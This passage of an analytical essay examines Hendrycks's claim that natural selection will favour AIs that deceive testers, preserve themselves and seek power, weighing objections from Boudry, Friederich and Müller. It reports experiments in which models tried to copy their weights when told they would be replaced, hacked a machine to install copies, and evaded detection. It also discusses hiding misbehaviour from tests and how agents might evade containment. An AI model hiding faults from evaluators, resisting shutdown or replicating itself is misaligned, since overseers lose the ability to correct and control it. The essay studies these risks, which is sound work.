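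Hendrycks also makes an argument that does rely on selection. In a large population of AIs, he writes, a few may be able to hide dangerous tendencies. People will be less likely to turn those AIs off, so deception will become more common. To support this, he argues that human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, but both survive because some individuals hold back whenever they might be caught.

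How much a test for misbehavior favors deceptive agents depends on which other agents pass it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents are harmless, 90 misbehave openly, and 10 misbehave only outside tests. A test that catches every open offender leaves 910 agents. The concealers go from a tenth of the misbehaving agents to all of them, but their share of the whole population rises only from 1 to 1.1 percent, and repeating the test doesn't raise it further. The test favors concealment over open misbehavior but not over good behavior, because harmless agents pass too.

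Boudry wrote in Quillette that the pests and bacteria best at evading destruction are the ones that reproduce. Antibiotics select strongly for evasion because they attack susceptible bacteria whether or not the bacteria do harm, whereas a safety test is supposed to spare agents that behave well.

Concealment can still become common if agents that hide their misbehavior earn more after the test. Suppose customers therefore expand the concealers by 20 percent per generation and the harmless agents by only 10 percent. The concealers then grow to 2.6 percent of the population after ten generations and 46 percent after fifty. Inheritance matters because it lets a small advantage accumulate while the test keeps removing open offenders. The customers still want only the earnings, so the growth would end if they discovered the misbehavior and disliked it enough to stop ordering these agents.

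Developers could also spread concealment by retraining the agents that fail. If retraining corrects 80 of the 90 open offenders and teaches the other 10 to hide the same conduct, the number of concealers doubles from 10 to 20. As in case B among the hundred agents, no agent has replaced another. Retraining could teach concealment to a single model in one laboratory, so a developer has reason to worry about it even without competition.

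A model can change its behavior because it is being tested only if it recognizes the test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Hendrycks's argument requires models that behave better when they recognize a test, but recognizing one can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, as Claude Fable 5's reasoning about the skipped payment in the vending simulation suggests.

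Developers do sometimes give up a model when testing exposes its faults, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But that decision doesn't show how many faults the tests miss.

### Does concealment presuppose selfishness?

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would hide its aims if it understood how people were selecting it. They call the argument circular because an agent can hide selfish aims only if it already has them.

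The objection is right about where selfishness comes from but weaker against an account of how it persists. A mutation produces the first resistant bacterium, and the antibiotic explains only why its descendants take over. Similarly, an accident of training might produce a slightly selfish agent, which might then persist because it can fool the tests.

Hendrycks would then need a reason to expect such accidents. He could take one from the older arguments about flawed training or about goals that make self-preservation useful. But he criticized earlier accounts for relying on particular failures and offered natural selection as a more robust argument. If selection can only preserve selfishness that a training failure has already produced, his argument depends on the same failures.

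He could also answer that an agent might hide its conduct without malice, because doing so helps it reach a goal. An insurer's agent assigned to close claims quickly might conceal a skipped check to avoid a delay. This answer avoids the circularity, since the agent needs no interest in its own survival. But it supports a weaker conclusion. The agent puts its assignment ahead of honesty, which is bad for the insurer, but it has not put itself ahead of people.

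Hendrycks also suggests that selfishness could emerge after release. An agent with slight selfish tendencies might gain power and find that acting on them helps with its other goals. He calls such scenarios speculative. If the tendencies are too slight to affect the agent's behavior during testing, it has little to conceal, so the scenario is more a reason to keep monitoring agents after release than to expect deception during tests.

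In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They add that this leverage could help a system gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation, and that uncontrolled evolution could then begin. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has no stake in its own propagation and so only appears to deceive, just as a model that declares its love only appears to be in love.

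Boudry rightly accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, since a false statement that loses a customer money does the same harm whether or not the model has interests of its own. But in the sequence that Müller and his co-authors describe, deception that came from training could exist before uncontrolled evolution begins. Selection might then spread that deception, but could not be what first produced it.

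### Evidence across generations

A Darwinian account also has to show that selfishness builds up gradually, as Boudry and Friederich require. They know of no compelling reason to expect that it will. They don't rule out a catastrophe from deceptive AI, but they think it would need a different explanation if the selfishness had not built up gradually.

The example of fifty generations of concealers meets only part of this demand. It shows how a filter could keep designers from noticing a trait while it spreads, but the concealers become more numerous without becoming more selfish. For selfishness itself to increase, the more selfish variants would have to pass the tests as reliably as the less selfish ones and then bring in more orders. Hendrycks gives no evidence that they would.

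P7 is therefore well supported as a claim about hidden information. People will tend to adopt agents that please them and tell them plausible falsehoods when mistakes are hard to discover and carry little penalty for the developer. If P7 means that selection will fill the world with agents that hide selfish aims from their makers, it describes a possibility that nobody has observed in the experiments above. The 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, by Müller and his co-authors, proposes changing selection pressures so that deception puts AI systems at a disadvantage. Later audits and larger penalties would do this by raising *q* and *k*, and they would help whether deception spreads through selection or through people's mistakes.

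Researchers could look for the selection effect directly by starting two lines of agents from the same model and producing new variants in each generation. In the first line, they would keep the variants that score best on a fixed safety test. In the second, they would choose at random among variants of similar ability. After ten generations, they would compare behavior on the test with behavior in situations the agents have no reason to regard as tests. If selection favors concealment, the gap between the two should grow in the first line and stay about the same in the second.

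They should also run a third line in which they retrain one model whenever it fails, without choosing among variants. If the gap grows just as fast in that line, retraining is enough to explain it. To check that agents inherit the gap, they would need to test whether the descendants of a strong concealer conceal more than other agents trained on the same new data.

Comparing commercial models released in successive years would be much less informative. Newer models are more capable, so they will probably recognize tests more often even if no one has selected for concealment. A useful comparison would need models of similar ability whose ancestors faced different tests, and only the companies that built them are likely to have the necessary records.

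## Self-preservation, power-seeking and self-copying

An agent benefits from hiding its faults only if it stays in use. Hendrycks's eighth premise (P8) is that agents that preserve themselves and seek power will persist, and that AIs will eventually shape their own successors. The first half is about agents that people still run, and people's preferences and the difficulty of switching agents explain most of the evidence for it. The second half is about a later stage, when people have lost control of how agents are copied and natural selection could produce results that nobody wants.

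### Is it true by definition?

Hendrycks writes that "by definition" an AI that does not preserve itself will be less likely to propagate. But preserving oneself and propagating are different things, so whether one helps an AI do the other is a question of fact. Pacific salmon, for example, die after spawning and have still left plenty of descendants.

In the simple model of loyal and selfish agents, self-preservation would lower the share of agents that people shut down, but it might also lower the number of new copies they order. Suppose that each quarter, for every 100 agents of a type that is easy to shut down, people order 25 new copies and shut down 10, so the type grows by 15 percent. For every 100 agents of a type that resists shutdown, they manage to shut down only 2, but the difficulty leads them to order only 12, so that type grows by 10 percent. If the two types start out equal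 in number, the type that is easy to shut down makes up 63 percent of the total after three years.

Hendrycks supports his claim by comparing an AI that is easy to deactivate with one so tightly integrated into daily operations that removing it would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive if the two are otherwise alike. But he doesn't say who integrated it. In most firms, managers and engineers would do that, and the agent might only have done its assigned work.

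### Three ways to stay in use

An agent can stay in use because people want it, because replacing it is costly, or because it acts to stay in use. Only the last of these is self-preservation in the ordinary sense.

Switching costs alone can keep an agent in use for years. Suppose the insurer would have to spend $600,000 on new software, testing and staff training to replace its claims agent, and a better agent would save $20,000 a month. If the insurer expects to use the new agent for two years, it would save only $480,000, so it keeps the old one. Over three years it would save $720,000, so it switches. The old agent's conduct isn't part of the calculation. Its vendor may have raised the switching cost on purpose, perhaps by storing records in a format that rivals can't read, but that would reflect the vendor's intent rather than the agent's.

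Lock-in of this sort keeps an agent in place without making it more common. Buyers who expect it may order fewer copies, and a rival vendor can advertise that its agent is easy to remove. Lock-in is still dangerous, even if every agent is perfectly docile, because a firm that discovers a serious fault in its agent may put off replacing it.

An outsider could test the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. If someone else offers to pay for the replacement and the insurer still keeps its agent, the insurer wants it; if the insurer drops the agent, the cost was the obstacle. The third explanation is that the agent persuaded the managers to keep it, for instance by arguing that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable, which is one of Hendrycks's examples. To check for that, the insurer could have one group of managers decide after consulting the agent and another decide without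 it.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattery it had tried to correct that spring, from ChatGPT without notice. Thousands of users protested on Reddit and X. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), Sam Altman relented within five days and restored the model for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The figures may differ because one measures the time until OpenAI promised to restore the model and the other the time until it did.

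OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and had needed more time to move important work, such as creative brainstorming, to another model. They wanted to keep GPT-4o both because they liked it and because replacing it took work. Clubic describes users who had spent months refining their prompts and building working routines around GPT-4o.

Some users were also attached to GPT-4o. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the days of the first withdrawal. Over a third treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Hendrycks had predicted that some AIs would take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and that governments might then grant AIs a right not to be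 deactivated. GPT-4o did win people's affection. Lai also found that posts describing the change as forced or imposed were especially likely to raise rights, consent and autonomy, but the users meant their own right to choose.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did not reverse the decision. More than 20,000 people signed a petition. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* describes how some people wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, and others threatened to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI replied that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

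Clubic points out that 0.1 percent of 800 million users is still 800,000 people. The percentage probably understates demand, because free users had lost access to GPT-4o in August. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1 percent of all users is 2 percent of those who could still choose it.

GPT-4o's traits mattered, since OpenAI retired three other older models from ChatGPT on the same day and the protests were about GPT-4o. User demand brought it back in August but was not enough to keep it in February, though many of the same people still wanted it. OpenAI made the decision both times. By February, the company had newer models to offer and faced several lawsuits over deaths, including some cases in which people had talked with GPT-4o at length about plans for suicide. As far as these reports show, the model took no part in the campaigning.

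Part of what users liked about GPT-4o outlasted the model. OpenAI says it used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth of the answers. Warmth survived as a trait because developers built it into new models, which they could do without keeping GPT-4o in service.

Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In October, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while keeping the training data and methods secret. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable hardware could run and modify GPT-4o, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else could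 withdraw it with a single decision. The model would still spread only because people wanted it.

### Models that try to avoid replacement

Evidence that models act to stay in use comes from tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a group of computers and put them under pressure in their work, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

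One explanation is that models learn such conduct from human writing. Boudry attributes most apparent malice in language models to their ability to continue a story. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who says that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do.

Another explanation is that the model resists replacement because it is trying to finish a task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. Boudry considers this argument weak and speculative, and he and Friederich set it aside in their paper. Even a weak argument matters here, because if either explanation is right, a model can resist replacement even though no earlier model gained a copy by resisting.

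Researchers could test these explanations separately by telling the model that its replacement will complete the same task. A model that was resisting in order to get the task done should then stop resisting. If it still resists, they could reword the scenario so that it no longer resembles a story about a rebellious machine. To show that selection was responsible, they would need evidence that developers had repeatedly kept the more resistant variants without noticing, and that resistance had grown as a result.

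Boudry notes that developers respond to such findings by retraining the model, which works against resistance whenever they notice it.

He is less convincing when he says that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. An agent without that desire could still refuse to stop because it has a job to finish, and its owner would be just as unable to switch it off.

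Hendrycks argues that selection favors power-seeking because an agent with more influence and resources will be better at accomplishing its creator's goals, which leads to further adoption. An insurer might raise its agent's budget from $10,000 to $1 million because the agent invests the money well, and the insurer can lower the budget again next year. Owners have no similar reason to want an agent whose budget they can't lower. Hendrycks adds that an agent might coerce its user into keeping it. That would be a self-spreading trait if it worked, but the tests described here don't show that agents have gained customers or copies this way.

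### When people no longer control copying

Hendrycks expects that once AIs run the development of new AIs, they could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. The systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from what the programmers intended. Self-preservation could then spread even if people didn't want it to, because their orders and cancellations would no longer determine which AIs exist.

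Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about this stage, provided that superintelligent AIs reproduce without human supervision and compete to survive. In that case, they expect selection to favor the most dominant and power-hungry AIs, which would resist being reprogrammed or switched off. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry has since written that he finds it plausible that this will happen at some point, by accident or because someone deliberately releases such a system.

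In their 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call an AI "evolvable" if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract in The Living Library. Rana and Singh list the essential elements as replication, heredity, variation and selection. Müller and his co-authors predict selfishness only if, in addition to Lewontin's conditions, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes.

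Under those conditions, they write, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They think the level of complexity at which AI can evolve still greater complexity by itself may be a more critical threshold than human-level intelligence. They think several developments bring that threshold closer, including programs that breed better prompts or models, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AIs that write software for robots.

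They also suggest that evolvable AI could be a new "major transition" in evolution, a change in what reproduces as a unit, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that, unlike most organisms, an AI could pass on what it had learned and improve by design rather than by chance mutation. Both would make change faster, but design also involves foresight, so it would make selection less blind.

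Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He argues that it is not close, because people still control the copying. He also doubts that feral AI would end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He also expects obedient AIs to hunt down the feral ones.

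The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while feral AIs need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them. An escaped agent needs computers and electricity, so it depends on people as long as people keep the computers running. Boudry mentions an exception to his rule, the large Ice Age animals that humans hunted to extinction. He answers that feral AIs would face capable opponents, but this is true only if the obedient AIs keep up with them.

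### Why a partial cleanup can fail

Müller and his co-authors warn that an imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI would select for the ability to evade containment, just as widespread antibiotic use promotes resistance. Boudry accepts this point. A campaign to delete escaped agents also targets well-behaved copies, unlike a safety test.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running where nobody wants them, and their number grows by 20 percent each round. Operators then delete 30 percent of the ordinary copies, but only 10 percent of an evasive kind that starts with 10 copies. Each round multiplies the number of ordinary copies by 0.84 (1.2 × 0.7) and the number of evasive copies by 1.08 (1.2 × 0.9).

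| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 173 | 22 | 195 |
| 20 | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| 40 | 1 | 217 | 218 |

After twenty rounds, operators who looked only at the total would think they had nearly succeeded. Evasion spreads even though everyone with a say dislikes it, and only because copies inherit it. If all 1,000 copies had been identical and ordinary, about one would have remained after forty rounds of the same campaign. Copying is therefore less dangerous without inherited differences.

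Selection for evasion also differs from selection for hostility. A copy that runs quietly on a forgotten server might outlast one that attracts attention by attacking people. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people shaped. Feral AIs would likewise start with the habits their developers had trained into them.

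### AIs that design their successors

Even AIs outside human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich's point about large, planned redesigns applies whether human engineers or self-improving AIs carry them out. An AI that can predict the effects of a change, and designs its successor accordingly, acts as a breeder. People aren't in control of this process, so it isn't domestication, and the result could be terrible for them. But to predict the result, one would have to know the designing AI's goals, and knowing which traits help an AI survive would be much less useful.

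The objection points to a tension between the two halves of P8. An AI that puts its own existence first has a reason not to build a better AI that will replace it. It would build one only if it cared about another goal that the successor would also pursue. It would then face the problem human developers have now of making sure that a more capable system really has the intended goal.

Hendrycks could reply that AIs will change too fast for careful planning. A thousand modifications an hour leaves 3.6 seconds for each, hardly enough to learn how a change affects a week of work. AIs that modify themselves so quickly would rely on luck and selection, much as organisms do. But AIs that care what their successors are like would have a reason to slow down and test them.

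He has a better reply when there are many AIs that all plan ahead. Suppose ten of them design successors and compete for the same data centers. The designs that get the most computing power will become the most common, even if each designer wanted something different. Alchian's argument about firms applies here, because competition can select among planners, not only among people who act at random. Foresight would prevent this only if the AIs agreed on limits or one of them controlled the rest. But for now the owners of data centers decide who gets computing power, so this argument too is about what happens after they lose control.

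### What the self-copying tests show

*RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping it running. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 kinds of task. But a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts will pass about 52 percent of the time (1 − 0.93^10). The institute also tested the parts separately, never as one continuous process.

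Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole process in 2026. They instructed models to break into a computer with a deliberate weakness and no other defenses, and to install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81 percent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. These models copied an open model from Alibaba because the test gave them no access to their own weights.

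Several open models copied themselves. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it attempted the task, or 19 percent. It refused in another 77 runs, so its success rate over all 124 runs was 7 percent. In a separate demonstration, a smaller open model copied itself to a second computer, from there to a third, and from the third to a fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

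These results show what models can do when instructed, but not how often they would try on their own. Real targets also usually have better defenses. In the controlled runs, success fell to 6 percent by the third step. At that rate, an agent would need about seventeen attempts, on average, to make one working copy, and the population would shrink if operators usually found and deleted agents before they made that many attempts.

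Each copy in the tests also had the same weights and instructions as the one before it, so there was almost no inherited variation for selection to act on. Variation could arise if agents rewrote their instructions or passed on notes. Air and colleagues also consider people who release self-copying agents on purpose, as criminals already release computer worms. The person's wishes would explain the first copy, but later copies could keep spreading after that person changed their mind.

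In *Reply to Boudry*, published on July 2, 2026, Müller and his co-authors write that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting, but that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". They think such replication makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. The known escapes of 2026 were not a consequence of evolution either. Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of a restricted test environment, but Air and colleagues note that it did not transfer its weights or replicate.

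OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face later in July. A reader who commented on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* called their conduct functional self-preservation and replication, because they kept starting new short-lived environments to avoid detection. That was evasion, and it should worry anyone who runs such agents. It would count as evolution only if later agents had inherited differences from earlier ones and become more numerous because of those differences, and nothing reported about the breach shows that this happened.

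P8 is thus mostly an incentive argument when applied to agents in use today. These agents stay in use because people want them or because replacing them is costly. Tests of resistance to shutdown show a tendency to resist, but they don't show that this tendency helps agents spread. P8 is a good argument from selection when applied to agents that copy themselves beyond human control. It requires copies that differ, pass on their differences, and multiply faster than people can delete them. The ability to copy is improving quickly, but nobody has reported a population of AI agents that meets all these conditions.

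Companies' safety policies now give self-copying less weight. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release, according to Air and colleagues. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve. After an escape, investigators could begin by comparing the copies they find. If the copies are identical, the priority is to find the rest, but if they differ, investigators also need to know which kinds survived the first attempt to delete them.
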